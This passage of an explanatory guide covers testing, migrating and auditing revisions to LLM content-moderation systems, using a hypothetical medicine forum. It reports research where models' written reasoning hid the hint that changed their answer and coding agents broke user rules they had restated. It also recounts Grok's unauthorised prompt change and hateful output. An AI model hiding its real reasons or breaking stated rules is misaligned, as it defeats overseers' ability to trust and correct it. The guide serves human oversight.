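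4. **Every reviewer judges the same items.** Pinterest scores individual moderators, majority votes of three moderators, and language models with various prompts against the new labels.
5. **Two further checks run regularly.** One tests a model on the newest items, to detect when users' content has changed in ways the model cannot handle. The other repeats an old test with the same items, model and prompt. If that score changes, the likely cause is a fault in the system, such as a software bug.

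Pinterest also measures how often reviewers agree with one another. If they disagree, the policy may be ambiguous. If they agree with one another but not with the experts, they have probably all misunderstood the policy in the same way, and training can address that.

The search for gaps would work less well on a text forum because it would have to group posts by meaning instead of appearance. As in embedding search, it might put questions about returning tablets in the same group as offers of tablets. That group would count as covered even if the set contained only one kind, so the pharmacist would still have to check for both.

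### Why the overall score is not enough

Scoring reviewers against the new labels can miss regressions, as the forum's 1,000 posts show. Tian and colleagues argue that this scoring is "sufficient to detect regressions" because a reviewer who has become worse at applying the rules that remain valid will have a lower overall score.

Suppose the forum bans requests for prescription medicines as well as offers. The pharmacist relabels the golden set, changing 50 requests from "leave up" to "remove". The old model left all 50 up, as the old policy required. The new model removes all 50 but also makes 30 new mistakes on posts whose labels did not change. The results measured against the new labels are as follows.

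| Posts | Old version right | New version right |
|---|---|---|
| 50 whose label changed | 0 (0%) | 50 (100%) |
| 950 whose label stayed the same | 900 (94.7%) | 870 (91.6%) |
| All 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 920 (92%) |

The new version has a higher overall score, even though it is worse at applying the rules that are still valid. It scored 920 and would have scored 950 with the same fixes and no new mistakes, but the forum has no such version to compare it with.

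Pinterest keeps both the old and the new labels, so it could avoid this problem without more labeling by scoring the policy delta and the unchanged items separately. Gains on some unchanged items could still hide losses on others, so it should also list the negative flips.

An organization can set a limit on negative flips in advance. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) does this when teaching a model to decline image questions it cannot answer, by limiting how many previously correct answers the model may lose. The forum might accept up to ten negative flips in 1,000 posts, as long as none of those ten posts offers opioids.

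### Keeping the test cases useful

The people who decide the right answers should maintain the labels, and engineers should maintain the software that runs the tests. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends building the collection from the system's most important tasks and from past failures. The software would run this collection automatically whenever someone changes the model, the prompts, the search method or a large part of the documents. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) notes that suppliers' unannounced model updates can cause regressions, so an organization that relies on a supplier's model should also run the tests on a schedule.

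Each correction can supply new test cases. When the pharmacist complains that the model removed "Who takes back old pills?", someone should save the exact post, the right decision, the reason and the policy version. Ripple-down systems save these automatically as cornerstone cases, but in most other systems a person has to do it. The saved post tests only one wording, so the pharmacist should also write a few variants, including some that need the opposite decision, such as "Who wants my old pills?" The pharmacist should withhold some of these variants from the engineer until the revision is finished.

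Test cases become outdated when the policy changes their right answers or when members start writing about other things. They can also become uninformative. In Cacioli's comparison of the two Llama versions, more than half of the questions were ones that both versions always got right or both always got wrong, so those questions added nothing to the comparison. A forum might run its easiest cases less often, but it should not delete them, since a later revision could make the model fail one.

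Testing many revisions on the same golden set can also make a useless change look like an improvement. Suppose engineers test 20 changes to a prompt, none of which makes any real difference. At the usual 5% level, there is roughly a 40% chance that at least one will look significantly better. If they choose that version, they will have fitted the prompt to the test cases instead of the policy. Pinterest runs this risk because its engineers repeatedly revise prompts and test them on the same golden set. Its check on the newest items offers some protection, because the engineers have not yet tuned a prompt to them. A stricter approach is to reserve some cases for a single test before each release.

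### Language models as judges

Software can easily check whether a model answered "remove" or "leave up", but drafted replies have no single right wording, so many organizations have a second language model grade them. The grading model's errors can make a regression look much smaller than it is.

Suppose a judge approves 96% of good replies but also 75% of bad ones, roughly the error rates of the judges in *Beyond Consensus*. If 90% of the old version's replies are good, the judge approves 93.9% of them. If only 80% of the new version's replies are good, it approves 91.8%. The approval rate therefore falls by only about two percentage points when the share of good replies falls by ten.

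*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) presents a way to correct such scores using a set of cases that people have also labeled. In the example, the engineers would divide the observed fall of 2.1 points by 0.21, the difference between the judge's two approval rates, and recover the true fall of ten. But this magnifies random error in the scores nearly fivefold, so a test with a poor judge needs many more cases. The calculation also assumes that the judge is equally accurate on both versions' replies, which may be wrong if the revision makes replies longer or more confident.

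Changing the judge can also distort the comparison. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared how older and newer versions of three models graded the same research proposals. The newer version of Qwen was more lenient. The newer version of Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and 59% of the top 30% selection changed. This version still wrote specific comments on each proposal, so someone who read only the comments could easily have missed the problem.

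Zhang and Yang distinguish three ways a new judge can change the scores. If it is only stricter or more lenient, adjusting its scores is enough. If it ranks the cases differently, the organization has to grade the old outputs again. If it gives almost everything the same score, the organization should not use it. They propose about 200 trial gradings to find out which has happened. The simplest precaution is to have the same judge grade both versions' outputs, which requires the organization to save the old version's outputs.

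When a judge model continuously grades a deployed system's outputs, a falling score may mean that the system has become worse or that the judge has become stricter. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) distinguishes the two by having the current judge regularly grade a fixed set of outputs that people have already scored. If the judge's grades on this set shift, the judge must have changed. In simulations based on a real update from one Gemini model to another, the method identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs. When Li gave the judge a stricter prompt, the method identified the judge in 110 of 120 runs.

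### Testing on live traffic

Even a good golden set contains only the kinds of cases someone thought to include. In a shadow run, the operator sends a copy of each new case to the revised version and records its answer, but only the old version's answer takes effect. The forum could do this for a week without affecting any member.

Shadow runs also save experts' time. When there are only two decisions, every flip is a post on which the two versions disagree. If the versions behaved on 1,000 live posts as they did in the earlier test, the pharmacist could find all 50 fixes and 30 breaks by reading the 80 disagreements. Those 80 posts would not include the 50 that both versions got wrong, so the forum would still need random samples to measure accuracy. Drafted replies are harder to compare, because two good replies rarely have the same wording.

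Sheng and Lu studied whether software could predict negative flips from signals such as the new model's confidence, so that a system could send risky cases to a person or back to the old model. Confidence worked best for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while comparing the two versions' word probabilities was more often useful for harder mathematics and programming. No signal was best for every task or update, and most require access to the model's internal calculations, which many suppliers don't provide.

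A shadow run cannot show how people react to the new version, because they never see its answers. Shadow runs also work poorly for agents. If a bank's revised agent asks the customer a different question than the deployed agent did, nobody knows what the customer would have replied. The operator also has to prevent the revised agent from transferring real money.

In a gradual release, the revised version starts making real decisions for a small, randomly chosen share of users. The operator compares their results with everyone else's and increases the share if nothing goes wrong. Cursor used this principle in live comparisons of its programming models. The method shows how users react, but any mistakes affect real people.

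A gradual release also takes a long time to reveal rare errors. If the new version decides 5% of the forum's 1,000 weekly posts, it handles 50 a week. At a negative flip rate of 3%, it would wrongly decide one or two posts a week that the old version would have gotten right. To show that a serious error affects fewer than 0.1% of posts, the forum would need about 3,000 posts without that error, which would take 60 weeks at that pace. Appeals also would not reveal the offers that the new version missed. A gradual release is therefore best at catching frequent, visible problems that earlier tests missed.

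Checking the results too often can also mislead operators. An ordinary significance test has a 5% risk of a false alarm each time it is run, so the overall risk grows when the test is repeated as new data arrive. In Li's simulations, a common monitoring method that repeated such a test after every observation raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed. The forum should fix the date of the comparison in advance or use a method designed for continuous checking, such as Li's.

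Live results need the same breakdown as the golden set. Li simulated a mild decline in quality that affected only one topic. A monitor that combined all topics never detected it, but a system that monitored each topic separately did. The forum would have to track questions about leftover medicines separately from its other posts, or a sudden rise in wrongly removed questions could go unnoticed among thousands of correct decisions on other topics.

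## Keeping revisions working when the base model is replaced

Every revision depends to some extent on the model it was tested with. Operators sometimes replace that model because another is cheaper or more accurate, but often they have to replace it because the supplier withdraws it.

### How much notice operators get

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* explains that the company retires models to free computing capacity for new ones. The table compares the notice three large suppliers give customers who build on their models.

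| Supplier | Minimum notice | After the date | Recent example |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months for most models, 3 for specialized ones, sometimes 2 weeks for previews | Requests fail | GPT-5: 6 months, ending December 11, 2026 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Requests fail | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 61 days, ending November 30, 2026 |
| Google (Gemini API) | None stated in its release notes | Requests often go to a newer model | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 29 days, ending December 1, 2026 |

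These terms can change. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* policy promised at least six months' notice. OpenAI lists GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 for shutdown on January 14, 2027, three months after it notified customers. In September 2026, Google wrote that it would keep serving its Gemini 2.5 models until further notice, but about six weeks later it announced that it would retire two of them.

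The retirement date can also depend on where the operator buys access, because some cloud companies set their own schedules. KBY Technologies' *Microsoft Foundry Retires 29 Models by 31 January 2027* reports that 20 of the 29 models retiring on Microsoft's platform over eight weeks have no listed replacement.

GPT-4o's removal from ChatGPT in February 2026 disrupted many users, and VentureBeat reported on a movement to keep the model. OpenAI said business customers could still use it until April 3 in custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT with a customer's own instructions and documents. After that, instructions written and tested with GPT-4o had to work with another model.

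A model can also disappear without notice. On June 12, 2026, the US government barred Anthropic from providing its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to foreign nationals. Anthropic disabled them for everyone, as Fortune (2026) reported, while its older models kept working. Willison (2026) quotes the company's June 30 announcement that it would begin restoring access the next day. An organization that cannot stop work for almost three weeks needs a second model that it has already tested with its own revisions. No supplier can switch off a downloaded model, but the organization has to run it itself.

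### When the name stays the same

When requests fail, the operator at least knows that something has changed. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on August 13, 2026, and eight weeks later began sending requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. A forum that had chosen 3.7 Flash would have kept receiving answers, but from a model it had never tested. Google says requests for a retired model on its separate cloud platform typically return an error instead.

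Some model names, such as the alias "gemini-flash-latest", refer by design to whichever version the supplier currently prefers. A dated name is usually safer, but in May 2025 Google redirected even a dated preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro to a newer version. Redirection can also change the cost. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which collects Google's announcements, requests for Gemini 4 Argon will go to Gemini 4 Carbon from December 15, 2026. The price per unit of text is the same, but Carbon may write more reasoning on complex tasks, which would make those answers slower and more expensive.

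Chen, Zaharia and Zou drew wide attention to such changes in 2023 with *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, which compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. Accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of the model's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that both measures were misleading. Every number in the test was prime, and the March version tended to call any number prime while the June version tended to call any number composite, so neither could really do the task. The June programs failed largely because the model had put formatting marks around them that the researchers' software did not remove.

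The study is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4 had become less capable, but better evidence that a model's behavior can change enough to break software built around it. More recently, some results in Simpson and colleagues' test of chained exceptions changed between March and April 2026, even though the model name and prompt stayed the same. Pinterest repeats an old test with identical items and settings, which would detect a change like this but would not show whether the supplier had altered the model or a fault had appeared elsewhere in the system.

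### Rules and the format of answers

Rules that act on a model's output keep working only if the new model writes its output in the same form. For example, if a rule applies to invoices that the agent marks "rejected", and the new model writes "declined" instead, the rule will never apply and no error message will appear.

The names of an agent's tools can change too. In September 2026, Google replaced a version of its Antigravity agent, which writes programs and manages files. The old version created files with "write_file", and the new one uses "write_to_file". A safety rule that matched only the old name would stop working, and customers had 18 days to discover this before the old version shut down.

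Operators may also lose the settings they used to control the output. Some models let them write the first words of an answer, which forces the model to continue in a chosen format. Google's replacement for Gemini 2.5 Pro no longer allows this. Newer models from Google and Anthropic reject the temperature setting, which many operators lowered to make answers more repeatable.

A simple precaution is to count how often each rule applies before and after the switch. If a rule that corrected 40 invoices a week now corrects none, either the new model has stopped making the mistake or the rule no longer matches it. Someone has to read a few invoices to find out which. Even rules that need no model depend on the systems around them. PEIRS, for example, could not receive cases from its hospital's new information system.

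### How different models apply the same policy

Tian and colleagues compared five models on Pinterest's golden set for adult content. The engineers had developed one prompt to keep false positives low and another to balance false positives and false negatives. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between each model and a single non-expert human reviewer. A higher false-positive rate means the model flagged more harmless items.

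| Model | False-positive rate, low-false-positive prompt | False-positive rate, balanced prompt | Recall, low-false-positive prompt | Recall, balanced prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | −0.5 | +16.5 | −10.3 | +13.5 |
| GPT-4o | Not reported | +18.9 | Not reported | +6.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | Not reported | +20.0 | Not reported | +9.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +43.5 | +47.7 | +19.5 | +22.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +39.9 | +57.2 | +17.3 | +22.6 |

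With balanced prompts, the models' false-positive rates were 16.5 to 57.2 points above the human's. Accuracy varied much less, ranging from 0.9 points above the human's to 10.9 points below, because the models that flagged more harmless items also caught more violations. An operator who compared only accuracy would miss most of the difference. The gaps would probably be smaller on ordinary posts, because the golden set deliberately includes many difficult items.

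The choice of prompt also mattered far more for some models than for others. Switching from the low-false-positive prompt to the balanced one raised GPT-5's recall by 23.8 points but Gemini 2.5 Pro's by only 3. Tian and colleagues do not say whether the engineers used identical wording for every model or adapted it to each one. Either way, the effect differed between models, so the pharmacist could not assume that a prompt tuned on one model would strike the same balance on another.

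Instructions written to fix one model's mistakes are especially risky to keep when the model is replaced. Simpson and colleagues' advice about exemptions made Claude Opus 4.6 much less accurate but hardly affected GPT-5.4. A newer model is also not necessarily better at a given job. In *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one developer complained that newer models failed at a simple task that a retired preview had done reliably. That is only one person's experience, but an operator could use a golden set to check for similar failures.

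Pinterest can also use the same labels to test replacements for the models in the comparison, as long as the policy stays the same. Google already redirects requests for both Gemini models, and OpenAI plans to shut down the other three by mid-January 2027.

### Stored cases and embeddings

A case library consists of text and labels, so the forum can keep using it after replacing the model that makes the decisions. If the forum replaces the embedding model, however, it has to compute a new embedding for every stored case. Each embedding model arranges texts differently, so comparing a new post's embedding with old ones from another model would give meaningless similarities.

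In December 2025, Google gave users of one embedding model six weeks to recompute their embeddings. Users of another model didn't have to do this in November 2026, because the replacement arranged embeddings the same way as the preview version. Software can easily recompute the embeddings as long as the forum has kept the original posts and not just the lists of numbers.

The similarity thresholds take more work. If a new embedding model lowered every similarity in the earlier example about leftover sleeping pills by 0.15, no case would reach its threshold, and the forum would have to send the post to a human. The engineers would need to set the thresholds again using posts with known labels.

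### Giving one model another's lessons

Lessons are also ordinary text, but a model may write lessons that are mainly useful to itself. Tablan and colleagues tested this with the two stores of bank-service lessons that Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5 had each built from corrections. Each model attempted the same 97 tasks four times while searching the other's store. Neither could add or change lessons, so any improvement had to come from the other model's lessons.

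| Model using the store | Success without memory | Success with the other model's store | Gain on a 0-to-1 scale | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 28.9% | 0.224 | 0.160 to 0.289 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | 31.4% | 0.066 | 0.018 to 0.119 |

Mistral gained more mainly because Sonnet's store covered more of the tasks that Mistral could not do. The researchers called a task transferable if the model using the store had never solved it alone and the model that built the store had solved it at least once. There were 49 such tasks for Mistral and 7 for Sonnet. Both models succeeded in roughly 31% of attempts on these tasks (61 of 196 for Mistral and 9 of 28 for Sonnet). Sonnet's figure is very uncertain because four of its nine successes came from a single task.

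The average also doesn't show that Sonnet did worse on some tasks. According to the published results for each task, Sonnet with memory solved 14 tasks that it had never solved without memory, but it failed all four attempts at 8 tasks that it had solved without memory. It had solved six of those eight only once, so chance probably explains many of the losses. An expert should still check these tasks before switching models.

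Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *MemCollab* that giving a model notes from another model's attempts can make it less accurate than giving it no notes. They gave two small models notes drawn from the attempts of a larger one, Qwen2.5-32B, and measured their accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of programming problems.

| Model | Memory | MATH500 | GSM8K | MBPP | HumanEval |
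|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 52.2% | 85.4% | 47.9% | 42.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Its own | 60.0% | 86.2% | 50.2% | 42.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | The larger model's | 50.6% | 86.6% | 48.6% | 34.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | None | 27.4% | 73.0% | 37.0% | 29.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | Its own | 29.2% | 63.2% | 47.1% | 42.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | The larger model's | 18.8% | 56.6% | 35.8% | 34.1% |

In five of the eight comparisons, accuracy was lower with the larger model's notes than with no memory. Chang and colleagues attribute this to the notes containing the larger model's habits, such as preferred ways of solving a problem. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Llama's own notes also lowered its accuracy on GSM8K by almost 10 points.

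Two differences between the experiments may explain their results. Tablan and colleagues built lessons from verified solutions and tested them on the same tasks, while *MemCollab* used notes from a model's own attempts and tested them on new problems. Neither experiment used lessons written by experts, but an expert's correction is more like a verified solution, so it will probably transfer to a new model better than advice the old model wrote for itself.

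Chang and colleagues address this by having several models attempt the same problem and storing what separates the successful attempt from the others. With these notes, average accuracy rose from 57.1% to 71.6% for the small Qwen model and from 41.7% to 53.9% for Llama. Their system gives a model notes only from comparisons it took part in, so an operator would have to run a replacement model on old problems before it could benefit.

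### Fine-tuned models and edited weights

Adapters and direct edits are lost with the model they were made for. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned models together with their base models. It is also closing its self-service training, and existing customers won't be able to start new training jobs from January 6, 2027. A forum with a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 would lose the ability to train a successor on that service eight days before it lost the model. Google ended fine-tuning in its Gemini API in May 2025.

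The forum can still reuse the examples, labels and explanations behind the fine-tune. It could train a downloadable model on them, or put the pharmacist's principle back into the policy text and add the decisions to a case library. If the forum kept only the trained model, the pharmacist would have to reconstruct the corrections from memory, which is a strong reason to save the training data outside the supplier's platform.

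### Training a new version to agree with the old one

Developers who train their own models can reduce negative flips during training. Yan and colleagues' *Positive-Congruent Training* adds a penalty when the new model's predictions move away from the old model's:

loss = error on the correct labels + λ × Σ w(x) × D(old(x), new(x))

D measures how much the two models' predictions differ for a training case x. The weight w(x) is larger if the old model got that case right, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. The new model can therefore correct old mistakes with little penalty but incurs a larger one for changing a good answer.

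For language models, *MUSCLE* trains an adapter that keeps the new version closer to the old one. It reduced negative flips by up to 40% in an update from Llama 1 to Llama 2. At that rate, 18 of the forum's 30 broken posts would still be wrong. Another approach averages the predictions of several models trained from different random starts, which evens out their individual mistakes. But if the forum averaged five models, it would have to run all five on every post.

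If the penalty is too strong, the new model keeps some of the old one's mistakes and loses part of the improvement that justified the switch. The penalty also requires the old model's predictions, so developers must collect them before that model becomes unavailable. After a policy change, developers must check the old predictions against the new labels, or training will preserve decisions that are now wrong. Most customers of a hosted model can't use these methods because they don't control how the supplier trains the next version. They have to test the replacement and adjust their revisions to it.

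### Moving to a new model

The forum can prepare for a replacement long before it receives a retirement notice.

1. **Pin the version and save its answers.** Engineers use the most specific model name available and avoid "latest" aliases. They check the supplier's retirement dates regularly, which OpenAI also publishes in a form that software can read. While the old model still works, they run it several times on every golden-set case and save the answers. The prompts and test cases also need a home outside the supplier's platform, since OpenAI scheduled both its stored prompts and its testing service for shutdown on November 30, 2026.

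2. **Replay the tests without changing anything else.** The new model gets the same policy, rules and stored cases as the old one. Engineers first fix failures of format, such as "declined" instead of "rejected", because these can make correct decisions look wrong. They then list every case on which the two models disagree and compare cost and speed as well.

3. **Have experts review the flips.** The pharmacist reads the cases that changed and decides which changes matter. If the new model removes questions about returning tablets, they revise the wording and the engineers run the whole set again. Some flips may reveal that the old label was wrong or the policy unclear, in which case the pharmacist should correct the label or the policy before anyone adjusts the model's instructions.

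4. **Retire corrections that the new model no longer needs.** Engineers switch off one correction at a time and replay the tests. If the policy contains 12 sentences added to fix the old model's mistakes, this takes 12 runs, plus another with all the apparently unnecessary sentences removed together. The last run matters because two sentences may prevent the same mistake, so that removing either is harmless but removing both is not. The pharmacist keeps the cases behind each retired correction in the golden set, in case a later model repeats the mistake.

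5. **Try the new model on live posts before the deadline.** The forum does a shadow run first and then a gradual release, and keeps the old model available until both are finished.

Sixty days leave little time for the last step. At 1,000 posts a week, the forum would receive about 8,600 posts, about 860 of them offers. If the forum ran both models on every post and the new one caught every offer that the old one caught, the new model could still be missing as many as 0.35% of offers that the old one would catch. The forum therefore has to rely mainly on difficult cases collected in advance, and it should start testing possible replacements before its supplier announces a date.

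## Records of changes, permission to edit and rollback

After a year of revisions and perhaps a new base model, the forum's system may behave very differently from how it did at launch. If a member then asks why a post disappeared last spring, someone has to find out which model, policy, rules and stored cases the system was using at the time. An audit trail records this, along with who made each revision and why, which helps the forum undo a bad revision without losing the good ones.

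### What to record

The forum needs one record for each revision and another for each decision. The entry below, with invented details, shows how the forum might record the pharmacist's revision about leftover medicines.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Revision | Number 47, live from March 9, 2:10 p.m. |
| Change | Policy text, version 12 to version 13: questions about returning leftover medicines stay up unless the writer also offers to pass them on. Full text of both versions attached. |
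| Prompting case | "Where can I return leftover tablets?", which the model removed on March 2, and 19 similar posts |
| Reason | Local pharmacies now take back unused medicines |
| People | Proposed by the pharmacist, approved by the head moderator, published by the engineer on duty |
| Other parts in use | Exact model version, task instruction 4, rule set 31, case library as of March 8 |
| Tests | Golden set 8, 1,000 posts, five runs each: 24 fixed, 3 broken. The pharmacist read all 3 and found no offers among them. |
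| Depends on | Revision 39, which defined "prescription medicine" |
| To undo | Restore policy version 12 and rerun the golden set |
| Effect after two weeks | Wrongly removed questions fell from 20 a week to 2 |

The record should also include rejected proposals. The team at Argonne rejected nine of the twelve changes it considered, and without a record someone could easily propose those nine again.

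The record of a decision should contain the post, the time, the version of each part, the rules that applied, the stored cases that the search retrieved, the model's raw answer and the final decision. It should also identify the complete text that the model received, because software often assembles that text from several sources. The forum can save each version of the policy once and put its hash in the decision record, instead of saving the whole policy with every post. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and changing even one character almost certainly changes the code.

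Agent Gym, Omran and colleagues' invoice-correction framework, keeps much of this information. It stores each rule with its approver, the date, the cases it was designed for and the related section of the company's rules. For each corrected invoice, it logs which rules it checked, which ones applied and which language model it used. It also keeps the agent's original output beside the corrected one, so a reviewer can tell whether an error came from the agent or a rule.

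These records can contain sensitive information, since posts about medicines often mention illnesses, so the forum has to limit who can read the records and decide how long to keep them. Deleting them early protects members but makes later complaints harder to investigate.

### What the forum can reconstruct later

The forum can repeat a rule's decision exactly if it has kept the rule and the post it applied to. It can also repeat a vote among stored cases if it has kept the labels, thresholds and embeddings used at the time. A language model's decision is harder to repeat because most models choose their words partly at random. Even with randomness at its lowest setting, the decision may vary because a supplier's servers can round numbers differently depending on what other requests they are processing.

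A forum that runs a downloaded model can save the weights, the software and the random seed, then use them to repeat a past run almost exactly. If the model is hosted, the forum can repeat a run only while the supplier keeps offering the same version. Once the supplier retires that version, the forum can still prove what the model received and answered, but it can't run new tests on the model.

While the model is still available, repeated tests can show whether a revision affects a particular kind of decision. Suppose a member complains that the model removed a question about old inhalers. An engineer could run the post 20 times with the current policy and 20 times with the previous one. If the model removes it 18 times under the current policy and 3 times under the previous one, the revision is almost certainly making such removals more likely. The test cannot prove that the previous policy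 would have spared this member's post, because the model sometimes removed it under that policy too.

### Whether a model's reasoning explains its decision

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning can be saved, but it may not explain the model's decision. OpenAI says developers can review the reasoning of its gpt-oss-safeguard models to understand how the models reach their decisions. The European Commission's *AI Act* page, in contrast, says it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision.

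*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested how complete such reasoning is. Models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favored a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. A reviewer who read only the reasoning would usually have missed what changed the answer.

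Both models are now old, but research from 2026 gives similar reasons for caution. In Chance and Chang's tests on slurs, new definitions changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. In the TellOnce experiments, coding agents sometimes repeated a user's rule in their plans and then broke it.

Written reasoning is probably more reliable when the model cannot solve a task without writing down intermediate steps. Sorting a short post into "remove" or "leave up" rarely requires this. The forum should still save the reasoning, because it may reveal that the model mistook a question for an offer. But an engineer should test that explanation by changing the post or the policy and checking whether the decision changes. Some suppliers provide only a summary of the reasoning, which is even weaker evidence.

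### The changes to Grok's system prompt

Three incidents in 2025 involving Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X, show what can go wrong when an organization does not properly control or record changes. In February, users noticed an instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI's Igor Babuschkin attributed it to an employee who had recently come from OpenAI (Fortune, 2025). xAI removed the instruction after users pointed it out, and Babuschkin argued that this showed the value of letting people see the prompt.

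A more visible incident followed on May 14, when Grok began adding comments about "white genocide" in South Africa to conversations about unrelated subjects. Journalists and courts have widely disputed the claim that such a genocide is happening. According to xAI's explanation, which VentureBeat published in full, someone had made an unauthorized change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. The change told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI already required a review of prompt changes, but the person had bypassed it.

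xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where developers share files and their history of changes. It also promised to add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review, and to have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It did not name the person, publish the wording of the change or explain how the change had passed the review process.

Some of Grok's replies to users included the claim that a "rogue employee" had changed its prompt. This was not independent evidence, because a chatbot does not normally have access to its operator's edit history. The replies may have repeated xAI's statement or users' speculation.

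Less than two months later, Grok posted antisemitic messages, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces much of xAI's account. At about 11 p.m. on July 7, the company updated software that ran before the model received a post. The update unexpectedly added old instructions that xAI had stopped using, and they remained active for 16 hours. xAI switched the bot off the next afternoon.

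To find the cause, xAI removed or changed parts of the instructions and tested the results. It concluded that three lines had together led Grok to continue the hateful opinions in a thread when it should have refused. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", another told it to reflect the tone and context of a post, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging. The company said the underlying language model had not changed.

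Users had already been discussing a different revision. On July 8, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* that xAI had deliberately told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased. xAI later blamed the old instructions instead. Outsiders had no good way to check that explanation because they could not rerun Grok with each set of instructions.

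The line about offending people never appeared in the public record of prompts that xAI had promised in May, as Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*. xAI copied its prompts to GitHub by hand, and Willison recommended publishing them automatically whenever the company put a new one into use. Even automatic publishing would have missed the added instructions if it had covered only the main prompt file, so the company needed a record of the complete text that reached the model.

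xAI deleted the old instructions, tested Grok again on the posts that had triggered the bad replies, and said it had added monitoring and checks before release. The public history did work for a smaller problem later that month. Grok 4 had been searching for Musk's opinions when users asked for its own, and Willison (2025) could link to the exact lines that xAI added to prevent this.

Such histories are still uncommon. The Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025) compared eight AI companies in November 2025 and found that only Anthropic and xAI published the system prompts of their main chatbots. As of September 2026, xAI's GitHub page, now under the name SpaceXAI, showed no update to the prompts since November 18, 2025. The company may have left the prompts unchanged for ten months, but more likely it stopped publishing the changes.

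### Who may propose, approve and publish

Many people should be able to propose a revision, since moderators and ordinary members also notice mistakes. Whoever approves it must understand the policy and have seen the test results. Software can then handle publishing and accept only approved versions. If an engineer can still edit the live prompt directly, they can bypass approval, as happened at xAI in May.

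The same protection has to cover everything that can alter the model's input or output. In July, the harmful change came from software that most people would not have considered part of the prompt. The forum should therefore run its tests on the fully assembled input, even after a change meant to affect only the software.

Requiring a second approver delays revisions, but the delay often does little harm compared with a bad revision. In the forum's example, the old model wrongly removed 20 questions about leftover medicines a week, so waiting two days for approval would mean about six more wrong removals. The faulty exemption for the word "leftover" let through 15 offers of prescription medicine a week. Nobody would appeal against those, so the mistake might last four weeks and let through 60. If a second approver caught such a mistake in only one revision out of ten, they would stop an average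 of six offers per revision. An offer does more harm than a wrongly removed question, so the delay would be worthwhile.

A single approver makes more sense when a revision affects few cases, people would quickly notice a mistake and the forum can easily reverse it. Correcting one stored case might meet these conditions, but revising a policy sentence that applies to every post about medicines probably would not. Agent Gym similarly lets experts approve individual correction rules but requires several people to approve changes to the agent's core rules.

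A second approver is most useful if they know something the first does not. The pharmacist knows which medicines are dangerous, while an experienced moderator knows how sellers disguise their offers. Two pharmacists might overlook the same trick. The second approver also needs enough time to read the broken test cases, or approval will become a formality.

Urgent fixes need a shorter procedure. One person on duty could have permission to switch off a rule, restore a tested version or send certain posts to human moderators, but not to write new policy. These actions are safer than adding a new instruction because the forum already knows roughly what they do. Sometimes a new instruction is still the fastest way to limit harm, as when OpenAI edited GPT-4o's system prompt before it could restore the earlier model. The forum could let such an instruction expire after 24 hours unless a second person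 approves it. Someone should also count how often people use the urgent procedure, because it is an easy way to avoid review.

### Rolling back a revision

Restoring an earlier file is usually the easy part of a rollback. The revision may already have affected other parts of the system, as the table shows.

| What the revision changed | What to restore | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | The earlier rule set | Someone may have deleted an instruction that the new rule made unnecessary |
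| Policy text | The earlier wording | Stored cases and test labels may still follow the new policy |
| Stored cases | The earlier entries and labels | The system may have used the bad entries to label other cases |
| Weights | The saved model or adapter | The system loses every other lesson from the same training run |
| Base model | The earlier version, if the supplier still offers it | Prompts and thresholds may already be adjusted to the new model |

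A rollback does not reverse past decisions. If a faulty revision was active for three days, the forum can use its decision records to find the posts the system judged in that time and judge them again with the restored version. Without those records, it would have to rely on appeals.

Undoing an old revision is especially risky when later ones depend on it. Suppose the pharmacist's new wording catches disguised offers so well that an engineer retires a keyword rule a month later. If someone then restores the old wording because it handled another kind of post better, the forum has neither the new wording nor the keyword rule, and disguised offers that the rule used to catch can get through.

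If a forum adds ten revisions one at a time, testing the system after each, and later undoes the third, it creates a combination that nobody has tested. Ten revisions that can each be on or off allow 1,024 combinations, and the forum has tested only 11, including the original system.

The forum has two safer options. It can restore a complete snapshot of the model, policy, rules and cases from before the faulty revision, then re-add the later revisions one at a time. This takes longer but starts from a combination that worked. Alternatively, it can remove only the faulty revision, check the entries that list it as a dependency, and run the whole golden set before release. In an emergency, it could restore the snapshot and decide afterwards which later revisions to bring back.

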